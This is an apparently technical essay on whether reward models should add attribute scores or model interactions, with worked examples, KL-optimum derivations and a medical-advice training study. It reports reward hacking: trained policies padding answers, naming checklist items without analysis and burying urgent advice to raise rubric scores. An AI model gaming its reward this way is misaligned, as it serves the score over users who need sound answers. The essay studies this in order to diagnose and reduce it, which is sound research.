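The gap between two Bradley-Terry scores is a log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's wins to its losses against the other. In the example, the gap between a correct and a wrong answer is 1.6 when both are clear, which implies that the correct answer wins 83% of the time. When both are unclear, the gap falls to 0.4 and the implied win rate to 60%. *D* measures how much the judges' agreement changes between these two cases.

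One explanation is that people value correctness more in a clear answer than in a muddled one. Another is that they value it equally in both but can't always tell whether a muddled answer is right. Their choices between muddled answers would then be closer to guesses, and a reward model trained on those choices would have a *D* of 1.2 even if everyone's utilities were additive.

The opposite error is possible too, since judges may agree as strongly about a slightly wrong dose as about a fatal one.

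Economists who fit similar models to choices avoid the problem by making an assumption. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used 115,396 votes on Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers, to estimate what people want. They assumed that the random part of each choice has the same spread for every answer, which lets them measure utility in log-odds. If muddled answers made people's choices more random, that assumption would fail and part of the extra randomness could appear as an interaction.

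*D* therefore shows what the policy will learn to pursue, but not whether people want it. To test that, an analyst would have to offer people the paired lotteries over the same four answers. If *D* was near zero but people preferred the lottery that keeps correctness and clarity together, the reward model would lack an interaction that people care about.

### Controls

Each edit should change one attribute and nothing else. *RATE* (2024) estimates how much a single attribute affects a reward model's score. It uses rewritten answers because comparing existing ones can mix up the effects of two attributes, such as helpfulness and length when the helpful answers in a dataset also tend to be long.

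An interaction makes even a well-measured single effect hard to interpret. In the example, correctness adds 1.6 points to clear answers and 0.4 to unclear ones. The average effect of correctness is therefore 1.48 points in a dataset where 90% of the answers are clear and 0.52 in one where 10% are. Two researchers could correctly report very different effects for the same reward model because they used different datasets.

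Rewriting can also change scores for reasons unrelated to the attributes. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, asked a language model to change the tone of some answers while keeping their meaning. The reward model's preference matched the human choice in 74% of pairs before the rewriting and 71% after. If the analyst keeps the original as the best version and has a model write the other three, any trace of the rewriting affects only those three. A trace that raises each of their scores by 0.3 would make *D* 0.3 too low. Having the same model rewrite all four versions removes this bias if the trace affects each score equally.

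Some edits meant to change one quality can also change another. For instance, making the wording of a dose less clear can make the dose wrong. To check for this, people who don't know which version they are reading could rate each one for correctness and clarity.

One set of four answers is far too few to estimate *D* reliably. If scores for different wordings of the same version have a standard deviation of 0.5, the *D* from a single set has a standard deviation of 1.0, because it combines four separate errors. That is almost as large as the *D* in the example. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces it to 0.1, plus any variation from real differences between prompts. The analyst should report those differences too, since an average of zero could mean that *D* is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half.

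A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, but a language model acting as a judge may not. *PRISM* (Yamamoto and Kuroki, 2026) measured how a judge's scores for summaries changed when it was told to give an attribute more or less weight. When the judge rated 16 summaries at once, the changes correlated at 0.68 between two runs with the summaries in the same order and at 0.32 between runs with different orders. Averaging over eight orders raised the correlation to 0.78.

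Coarse scores can also create a false interaction. If a judge's true opinions of the four versions are 1.0, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.8, *D* is 0. Rounded to whole numbers, the scores become 1, 1, 1 and 2, and *D* is 1. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models rate people, found that rounding raised the rate of false alarms for every method tested. For comparison, the researchers also used a pair of small changes that they did not expect to interact. For a reward model, the analyst could replace one word with a synonym and change a name that has no bearing on the answer. If those edits typically give a *D* of 0.3, then a *D* of 0.3 for correctness and clarity is only weak evidence that the two interact.

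### Correlation between scores is not a test

Papers on reward models sometimes use "independent" to mean uncorrelated, then treat this as a reason to add scores up. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (Miao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for AI agents that operate websites and apps. The model scores each step on five attributes, such as helpfulness, efficiency and coherence with the previous step, and adds the scores using weights that depend on the prompt. The paper reports that the correlations between the five scores are all below 0.47, "indicating independence".

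A correlation of 0.47 does not even show that the scores are statistically independent, and no correlation could show that their values are additive, because a correlation depends on which answers are in the dataset. In the four-version test, each combination of correctness and clarity appears once, so the correlation between them is exactly zero, but *D* is 1.2. If a dataset contained 40 copies of the best answer, 40 of the worst and 10 of each of the others, the correlation would be 0.6, but *D* would still be 1.2 because the reward model would score each answer the same way.

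Miao and colleagues did run experiments with a four-way design, but they measured how often an agent succeeded when its reward included different combinations of the five scores. On WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, the success rate was 20.6% with no scores, 26.1% with helpfulness, 24.7% with the odds of success, and 31.4% with both. That is 1.2 percentage points more than the two separate gains would add up to. On Android World, a set of phone tasks, the combination fell 0.6 points short of that sum. The experiments tested whether two scores are more useful together for choosing actions, but not whether coherence is worth as much in a step that ruins the task as in one that completes it.

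Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, make a similar argument with a theorem. They study models that handle both images and text, trained on the sum of a format score and an accuracy score. The theorem bounds the loss from optimising each score separately instead of their sum, and the bound is tighter when the scores have low covariance. They argue that the covariance between format and accuracy is typically small, and that this explains why adding the two works well in practice.

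However, the theorem measures the loss in terms of the sum itself, so it can show that two ways of maximising the sum give similar results, but not that the sum is the right thing to maximise. Adams and colleagues later defend the same design by arguing that the scores are positively correlated, and report that their measure of alignment between the scores rose from 0.05 to 0.71 during training. A correlation, whether low or high, doesn't show whether a wrong answer should get as much credit for good formatting as a right one.

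### What researchers have measured

The closest published measurement on a learned reward is in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Rusu, Praturu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. They fitted several kinds of reward, based mainly on a visitor's distance from 13 exhibits, to the paths of 18 visitors in a ceramics gallery. They then varied two distances while holding the other features at typical values, fitted the best sum to the resulting rewards, and examined what was left over. They also summarised the remainder with a difference of differences, the same idea as *D*.

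Only the rewards based on hyperbolic geometry, a kind of curved space, had an interaction, partly because of how Rusu and colleagues built the rewards. Two of the alternatives, a weighted sum and a squared distance in ordinary space, are additive by definition. The hyperbolic formula puts all the distances through a single curved function, so it almost always produces some interaction. The hyperbolic rewards also predicted visitors' paths best, which is some evidence that the interactions are real, but the comparison used only four test paths. The experiment did not involve text or attributes such as accuracy.

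Yamamoto and Kuroki come closer to testing judgments of language, but they varied the judge's instructions rather than the summaries. For each of 14 attributes, telling the judge to change that attribute's weight changed its scores more than repeating the original request did. Because each instruction concerned a single attribute, these results don't show how the judge values a summary that is good on two attributes at once.

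Rahul and colleagues provide the best-developed statistical method, which tests whether language models treat people with two identities differently from what each identity would predict. Many audits flag a combination if the model's ratings of it are further from average than its ratings of either identity alone. Rahul and colleagues show that this can happen even when the effects of the two identities simply add, without interacting. For example, if a model gives women 3 extra points for anxiety and Muslims 4 extra points for depression, adding these effects places a Muslim woman 5 points from the reference group by Pythagoras's theorem, which is further than either identity alone.

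Their alternative, the additive residual distance, first fits a sum of separate effects for all the attributes. It then measures how far a group's average ratings lie from the sum's prediction. In a balanced design, the distance for identities *a* and *b* is

$$\delta(a, b) = \lVert \bar{y}_{ab} - \bar{y}_a - \bar{y}_b + \bar{y} \rVert$$

where *ȳ* is the overall average, *ȳ*ₐ and *ȳ*ᵦ are the averages for each identity, and *ȳ*ₐᵦ is the average for people with both. With two yes-or-no attributes and a single score, this is a quarter of the size of *D*. In the medical example, the best sum predicts 1.7 for the correct and clear answer, which actually scores 2.0, so the distance is 0.3.

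On simulated data with no interactions, the usual rule combined with a standard significance test wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 combinations, while the new method flagged 0.09. Rahul and colleagues then asked 13 open models to rate 10,000 invented people in India. On average, 3.0% of the combinations had a significant interaction. Gender identity and sexual orientation interacted most, but the effects were small. On a scale from 0 to 21, a typical model rated a queer transgender person's anxiety 0.28 points lower than the sum of the separate effects would predict. Only about half of the flagged combinations were flagged again in a fresh sample.

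A further test, equivalent to a four-version test, changed only two labels in a description. It revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models. The main survey had missed this interaction because it included too few people with each combination. Analysts of reward models could face the same problem if they relied on existing answers, since answers that are clear but wrong in a particular way may be rare. The ratings were of people's personalities and moods, so the low share of interactions is not evidence that reward models are additive.

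Revel and colleagues studied a reward model trained for language, but their method could not detect interactions between features. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in a dataset of 160,800 pairs for 19 yes-or-no features, then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the reward. After the reward model was trained on this dataset, harmlessness added 2.09 points, up from −0.85, and eloquence added 0.81, down from 1.40. The regression has one term per feature, so each figure is an average over answers that vary in their other features.

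Adding one more term would turn this into an estimate of *D*:

$$r = \alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_{12}\,x_1 x_2$$

If *x*₁ is 1 when an answer is helpful, *x*₂ is 1 when it is harmless, and each is 0 otherwise, then *β*₁₂ equals *D*. This estimate would be less reliable than one from edited answers, because helpful and unhelpful answers also differ in ways the labels don't record.

The Arena study by Fradkin and colleagues has a similar gap. Its formula has no term that combines accuracy and style, so it can't show whether good formatting is worth more in an accurate answer. The formula does let the value of accuracy rise unevenly along the scale, and it lets the weights on accuracy and style vary with the prompt and the user.

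Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, included interactions between attributes, but studied people rather than a reward model. Fifty participants made 750 choices between email scenarios, picking the one in which they would rather have AI help with drafting. The emails varied in urgency, effort, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine. Four kinds of statistical model predicted the choices with an average accuracy of 59.7% using the four attributes alone and 59.5% with all six pairwise interactions added.

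This is weak evidence for additive preferences. The gap of 0.2 points amounts to one or two choices out of 750. Three of the four models, including a random forest and a neural network, can learn interactions from the separate attributes, so giving them the products adds little information. Only logistic regression needs the products to represent interactions, and its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 58.7% when it got them. Lai and colleagues also report that interactions made up 61.7% of the "feature importance" in the random forest, but this is also weak evidence for interactions. As they point out, the product of two attributes overlaps with each of them, so its importance can include their separate effects.

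All these measurements assume there is a stable set of values to measure. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested that assumption on six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They gave each model a description of a person's tastes and asked what the person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If a person would pay $300 for one room and $200 for another, and both cost the same, raising the first room's price by $100 should make the person indifferent.

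For each model, no single set of dollar values fitted all of its answers. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, its answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different options. Ford and colleagues let every item have its own value and did not assume that the values of its features add up, so non-additivity cannot explain these inconsistencies.

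Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that language models follow the von Neumann-Morgenstern rules more consistently when they reason before answering. But these rules, including the independence axiom, are about choices between gambles, and a model can follow them with any value of *D*.

The inconsistency that Ford and colleagues describe can occur in a judge that compares answers in pairs, but not in a trained reward model that gives each answer one fixed score, because every difference then comes from the same set of scores. An analyst can check a judge for it by computing *D* in two ways. The first takes the judge's preference for a correct answer over a wrong one when both are clear, and subtracts the same preference when both are unclear. The second takes its preference for a clear answer over an unclear one when both are correct, and subtracts the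 same preference when both are wrong. If the two results differ by more than noise, the judge has no single *D* for those attributes.

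## Why can an additive model predict choices well and still fail in training?

An additive model can predict choices well because ordinary choices rarely expose its errors. In training, an optimiser searches for the answers with the highest scores, and those may be the ones where the model's scores least reflect people's values.

In 1974 the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan explained why additive models predict well. According to von Winterfeldt, they showed that a weighted sum approximates non-additive preferences well if judgements contain some error and if more of each attribute is better whatever the levels of the others. They called the second condition conditional monotonicity. Ganzach describes it as the absence of a cross-over interaction, which means that one attribute can change how much another is worth but can't turn it from good to bad. Many rubric criteria probably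 satisfy this condition, but not all do. For example, if an answer gives the wrong dose, clear wording could do harm by making the dose easier to follow.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a 1961 experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson assigned values to ellipses with the formula *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where the letters stand for size, eccentricity and greyness. Every term is a product of two attributes, yet the sum of the three attributes correlated 0.97 with the values. People who estimated the values, with feedback after every trial, averaged a correlation of 0.84.

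The predictions of additive models usually correlate in the 0.80s or 0.90s with people's overall evaluations of outcomes that are certain. Von Winterfeldt points out that these high correlations may only show that sums approximate other functions well.

### A product that looks like a sum

Suppose an answer has accuracy *x* and clarity *y*, each between 0 and 1, and its true value is *xy*, so that neither attribute is worth anything without the other. If a dataset contains every combination equally often, the additive function with the smallest squared error is

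$$s(x, y) = \frac{x}{2} + \frac{y}{2} - \frac{1}{4}$$

For a fixed *x*, *xy* averages *x*/2, because *y* averages 1/2. Likewise, for a fixed *y*, it averages *y*/2. Adding these two averages counts the overall average of 1/4 twice, so we subtract it once to get *x*/2 + *y*/2 − 1/4. This sum differs from *xy* by (*x* − 1/2)(*y* − 1/2), which has a variance of 1/144. The variance of *xy* is 7/144, so the sum explains 6/7 of it, or about 86%.

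The sum predicts choices even better. For two answers drawn at random, *s* scores the better one higher in 11 out of 12 cases, or about 92%. In half of all pairs, one answer is ahead on both attributes, and any score that rises with both ranks those pairs correctly. All the mistakes come from the other half, where each answer is ahead on one attribute, and the sum still ranks five out of six of those pairs correctly.

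But *s* gives 0.25 both to (1, 0), an answer that is perfectly accurate but impossible to understand, and to (0.5, 0.5). Their true values are 0 and 0.25. A developer who saw 92% accuracy on held-out choices would have little reason to look for this error.

### What an optimiser does with the sum

Now suppose a length limit forces every answer to satisfy *x* + 1.25*y* = 1. Full accuracy uses all the space, and a unit of clarity takes a quarter more space than a unit of accuracy. Along this line *s* equals 0.15 + 0.1*x*, so an optimiser keeps increasing accuracy and reducing clarity until no clarity remains.

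| Accuracy, clarity | Additive score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.8 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.75, 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The optimiser picks (1, 0), which is worth nothing. The best answer within the limit is (0.5, 0.4), worth 0.2.

If answers are spread evenly along the line, *s* has exactly zero correlation with the true value and picks the better of two answers half the time, down from 92%. The same function is less accurate here because the limit has removed the easy pairs and left only trade-offs.

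Weighted sums tend to agree even when their weights differ, but Dawes notes that this holds only if the attributes are not negatively correlated. For example, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at 0.80 if *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and equally variable. If *X* and *Y* instead have correlation *ρ*, the two sums correlate at (4 + 5*ρ*)/(5 + 4*ρ*), which falls to 0.5 when *ρ* is −0.5 and to zero when *ρ* is −0.8. A binding budget between two attributes makes *ρ* strongly negative, and *ρ* is −1 on the budget line described above. Sums predict well in ordinary data because they are robust to differences in weights, and this robustness is therefore weakest where the policy has to give up one attribute for another.

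*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model can predict well on the data it was trained on and still be unreliable on the outputs that optimisation leads to. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies in training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on different prompts. These experiments did not test additive rewards separately, so they show only that accuracy is a poor guide to what training will produce.

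### Missing curvature or missing interaction?

*s* is also linear, so its failure doesn't show that the reward needs an interaction. On a straight budget line, a linear score is highest at one end, or ties at every point if its weights are proportional to the costs. Both ends are worth nothing here, so changing the weights would not fix the problem.

The curved sum √*x* + √*y* is additive, but it favours balance because the first units of each attribute add the most to the total. Under the same budget, it picks roughly (0.56, 0.36), which is worth 0.198, about 99% of the best possible value.

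The sum of the square roots explains slightly less of the variance in *xy* than *s* does (82% against 86%), but it ranks 96% of random pairs correctly. The function log *x* + log *y* ranks every pair correctly as long as both attributes are above zero, because it equals the logarithm of *xy*, and it picks (0.5, 0.4) exactly. A developer who minimised squared error would therefore choose *s*, which fails under the budget, while one who fitted a flexible sum to choices could find one that works. A formula that weights raw ratings, as ArmoRM's does, cannot first transform them with a function such as the square root or logarithm.

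Psychologists found the same ambiguity in people's ratings. In *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, Birnbaum (1974) asked people to rate how likeable a person described by two adjectives would be. Changing one adjective affected the rating more when the other was likeable. However, stretching the rating scale could remove this interaction, so it might have come from how people used the scale rather than from how they combined the adjectives.

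An additive model that sums logarithms can rank every answer correctly and still favour the wrong policy, because a policy's answers vary and training uses their average score. Suppose an answer's value is the product of its two scores. One policy always gives answers at (0.4, 0.4), with a value of 0.16. Another gives (1, 1) half the time and (0.1, 0.1) otherwise, with an average value of 0.505. The logarithmic sum averages −1.83 for the first policy and −2.30 for the second, so training would favour the first, which is much worse.

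*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a curved sum for language models. The method starts with a separate Bradley-Terry reward for each property, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and compares each answer with a reference answer. In the paper's example, one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both properties, while another does so with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other. Both answers have the same total raw score, because the second answer's very high score on one property makes up for its poor score on the other.

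Wang and colleagues instead add the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the logarithm of their product. The method assumes that judgements of the two properties are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, so the product is the chance that the answer is good on both counts. That chance is 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second. With a standard penalty, training then raises the first answer's probability by about 1.8 times as much as the second's. Without the independence assumption, they note, separate rewards for each property can't determine how likely an answer is to be good on all of them.

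With yes-or-no criteria, transforming a verdict only changes the weight on that criterion, so the designer can't add curvature. Suppose a policy meets one criterion with probability *p* and another, independently, with probability *q*, and its limited effort means that *p* + 1.25*q* = 1. If an answer is useful only when it meets both, the policy's average value is *pq*. An equally weighted sum averages *p*/2 + *q*/2, so, as in the earlier problem, training on it ends at *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, and no answer is useful. The designer can only fix this with a reward that depends on the two verdicts jointly. Conjunctive aggregation, which rewards an answer only if it meets both criteria, would lead to *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4.

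### When the sum does no harm

All of these failures need a cost or a limit. If we raise the budget in the accuracy and clarity example, the loss from using *s* shrinks and then disappears:

| Budget | The sum picks | True value | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.25 | (1, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | (1, 0.4) | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | (1, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.25 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

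Additive and conjunctive rewards have the same optimum when the policy can maximize every attribute at once. A designer who expects the policy to reach that optimum needs to model interactions only to speed up or steer learning. The two rewards can also share an optimum when the policy can't maximize every attribute, as they do here at a budget of 2.

Dawes describes a real decision where adding up ratings worked well. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on stopping power, likely injury and danger to bystanders, and then weighted the three equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, and the city adopted it. But Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight of the bullets were beaten by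 another on both stopping power and harm, so any weighting rule would have picked one of those eight. Weights and interactions could affect only which of the eight was chosen.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Language model training usually has a limit of another kind, the Kullback-Leibler penalty for moving away from the starting model. For one prompt, let *π*₀(*a*) be the starting model's probability of answer *a* and *r*(*a*) the reward. The policy that maximises average reward minus *β* times the penalty is

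$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so *r*(*a*) − *β* log(*π*(*a*)/*π*₀(*a*)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for *π* gives the formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its form back to statistical physics and to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

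If the reward is a sum, the exponential splits into a product:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1 + r_2}{\beta}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

Each attribute contributes one factor. Being correct multiplies an answer's probability by the same amount, relative to other answers, whether or not the answer is clear. For four versions of an answer, the formula gives

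$$\log\frac{\pi^*(\text{both})\,\pi^*(\text{neither})}{\pi^*(\text{first only})\,\pi^*(\text{second only})} = \log\frac{\pi_0(\text{both})\,\pi_0(\text{neither})}{\pi_0(\text{first only})\,\pi_0(\text{second only})} + \frac{D}{\beta}$$

where *D* is the interaction in the reward. The logarithm on each side measures how strongly the attributes go together. An additive reward, with a *D* of zero, makes both attributes more common but leaves this measure where it was in the starting model.

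Suppose the starting model gives an answer that is both correct and clear 1% of the time, and each of the other three combinations 33% of the time. An additive reward gives 1 point for each attribute, while a conjunctive reward gives 2 points only when the answer has both. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives a correct and clear answer under each reward.

| *β* | Additive reward | Conjunctive reward |
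|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| 0.25 | 45.0% | 96.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

With *β* at 1, the additive reward mostly replaces answers that have neither attribute with answers that have one. The share of answers with one attribute rises from 66% to about 82%, which is no improvement if half-good answers are worthless. As *β* falls, both rewards approach the same optimum. In this example the policy can write good answers, but they are rare in the starting model, and the penalty limits how much training raises their probability.

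The formula describes an ideal optimum, which actual training only approximates. To test how useful the product form is, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, trained small language models on separate rewards and then predicted the result of training on a weighted sum of those rewards. They multiplied the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its reward's weight, and gave the starting model the remaining weight. For combinations of 2 to 16 rewards, the predicted policies recovered most of the reward gain from real training, often with errors similar to the difference between two training runs. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) uses a similar split to build one policy from several, each tied to a single reward. Being able to combine policies this way is a practical argument for additive rewards, since a reward with an interaction does not split into one factor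 per attribute.

### When the reward leaves an attribute out

The reward in the *xy* example includes both attributes but combines them badly. Leaving one out can cause the same bad result. A reward that counted only accuracy would also pick (1, 0) under the first budget. The policy can sacrifice an omitted attribute even when people's values are perfectly additive.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed this problem with a model in which people care about several attributes, resources are limited, and the AI system's reward covers only some of the attributes. They proved that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to increase one that the reward covers.

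Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome has 5 of each, for a true utility of 20. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, the optimum has about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a true utility of about 14.1. The reward values the two attributes it includes correctly, so adding an interaction between them would not help.

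A second theorem gives the conditions under which such a reward eventually pushes utility below any given level. Roughly, large enough changes in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and an omitted attribute must have room to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can happen even when both utility and the resource limit are additive, provided that each attribute brings less and less utility for the resources it uses, so additive values don't prevent the failure. They study different remedies from those for a missing interaction, including stopping the system from changing the omitted attributes and letting people update the reward as the situation changes.

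*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies a similar argument to AI systems that divide a fixed amount of effort. It builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. The true objective in the paper's main model is a weighted sum, so the distortion can again occur without any interaction between the terms.

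Suppose two attributes matter equally, quality on each rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only one of them. If half of the system's motivation comes from the evaluation and half from the true objective, the unmeasured attribute has half the effective weight of the measured one. It then gets 20% of the effort instead of 50%, and total value falls by about 5%.

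Wang and Huang also argue that a single overall score measures only one dimension of quality, but a score equal to *xy* depends on both attributes, *x* and *y*.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, turns their theory into a check that developers can run before training. Developers list the qualities that matter and label each test with the qualities it targets, and the library flags any quality with too little coverage. If no test targets honesty, for example, honesty gets the maximum risk score of 1. The check can catch an omitted quality, but a rubric with good tests for both accuracy and clarity would pass even if it added the two together as *s* does.

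## Does adding up scores cause reward hacking?

Adding up scores causes some reward hacking, but it seems to explain less than half of the damage even in the experiment with the strongest evidence. Researchers trained models to give medical advice, kept the rubric's criteria word for word, and changed only how the verdicts were turned into a reward. This change recovered about a third of the quality lost by training on a sum. Missing criteria, lenient judges and the order in which a policy learns things can also cause reward hacking, even if people's values are perfectly additive.

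### The medical experiment

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with rubrics of about 30 criteria each. The reward was the standard weighted sum of a judge model's verdicts. Training ran for 300 steps of GRPO with eight answers per prompt and was repeated with three random seeds.

A different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then gave the policies two scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate HealthBench criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for instance whether it clearly says that the user needs emergency care.

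Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. For the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and checked them every 50 steps, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 at the first check.

The trained policy's answers averaged about 11,700 characters, up from 3,000. One of them first told the user to call 911 after 2,165 characters.

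Judge models that saw pairs of answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose them 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna, a model from another company, 94%. No physicians rated these answers, but on HealthBench's own test set, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as another physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect).

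### Changing only the aggregation

To find the cause, the researchers retrained the 4B model with one change at a time. Two of the changes kept the exact wording of the criteria but stopped scoring each criterion separately. One used conjunctive aggregation within a few groups of criteria, and the other used a single overall score (implicit aggregation).

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
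|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |

Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost (32%), and the overall score recovered 38%. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length alone was not the problem. The new weights did not help either, though they tripled the value of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests.

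A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage then rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little. The training data were not harmful in themselves, since appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the researchers instead trained the model to imitate example answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric.

These results are good evidence against the weighted sum, but the experiment also changed how the judge assessed answers. The researchers asked it for one verdict on whether all the criteria in a group held, rather than multiplying separate verdicts. A judge that reads several criteria together may notice problems it would miss when checking them one at a time. A judge that gives an overall score can also mark an answer down for faults that no criterion mentions, such as burying the main advice. Some of the recovery may therefore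 come from better judgement of the answer rather than from an interaction between the criteria.

### What each reward pays for

Grouping changes which improvements are worth making. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the policy meets criterion *i*. With a weighted sum, each criterion's effect on the expected reward is fixed by its share of the total weight. With all-or-nothing groups, and assuming that the policy meets the criteria independently of each other, the effect is

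$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{\substack{j \in \text{group } k \\ j \neq i}} p_j$$

where *Wₖ* is the total weight of the group that contains *i*. The product is the chance that the answer meets the rest of the group.

Suppose three equally weighted criteria make up 30% of a rubric. The policy meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one, such as choosing the right level of urgency, 20% of the time. If the scores are added, raising any of these probabilities by 10 percentage points adds 1 point out of 100 to the expected reward. If the three form a group that scores only when all are met, the same improvement adds 2.4 points for the hard criterion and only 0.5 for an easy one. The policy then gains little from the easy criteria until it can also meet the hard one.

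The researchers also measured these incentives before any training. They edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how much each reward changed, in points out of 100. The last column shows the results for ProRubric, the method they propose.

| Edit | Weighted sum | All-or-nothing groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
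| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The weighted sum raises an answer's score substantially for mentioning something on the checklist, and grouping removes that increase. But deleting the key advice barely lowers the score under any of the three rewards. Based on the formula, this may be because an answer that already fails another criterion in the group gets no credit for the key advice, so deleting it doesn't lower the score.

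A further edit added correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for, and raised the summed reward by 22.7 points, about three times as much as naming an item. Policies could therefore raise their reward by padding their answers with accurate material. This gain may not come from additivity, because a reader who values brevity could also have additive preferences, with a term for brevity that the rubric lacks.

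### ProRubric

ProRubric replaces a long checklist with two to five broader criteria, called dimensions. Before training, a language model assigns every original criterion to one dimension and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names a flaw that makes an answer fail that dimension however good the rest of the answer is. A dimension's weight is the total weight of its original criteria. Unlike Lv and colleagues' method, ProRubric does not require anyone to mark which criteria depend on which.

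One training prompt came from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four dimensions: recognising an emergency (weight 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). For example, an answer fails the first dimension if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

Training on these dimensions gave an appropriateness of 36.8 and a coverage of 35.0. The policy's answer to "My baby has a fever" met both of the physicians' criteria in 5,277 characters, about half the length of the answer from the policy trained on a sum. For the 8B model, appropriateness was 45.8, compared with 29.5 for the sum. For the 4B model, ProRubric also had a slightly higher average over seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, at 46.9 against 45.6.

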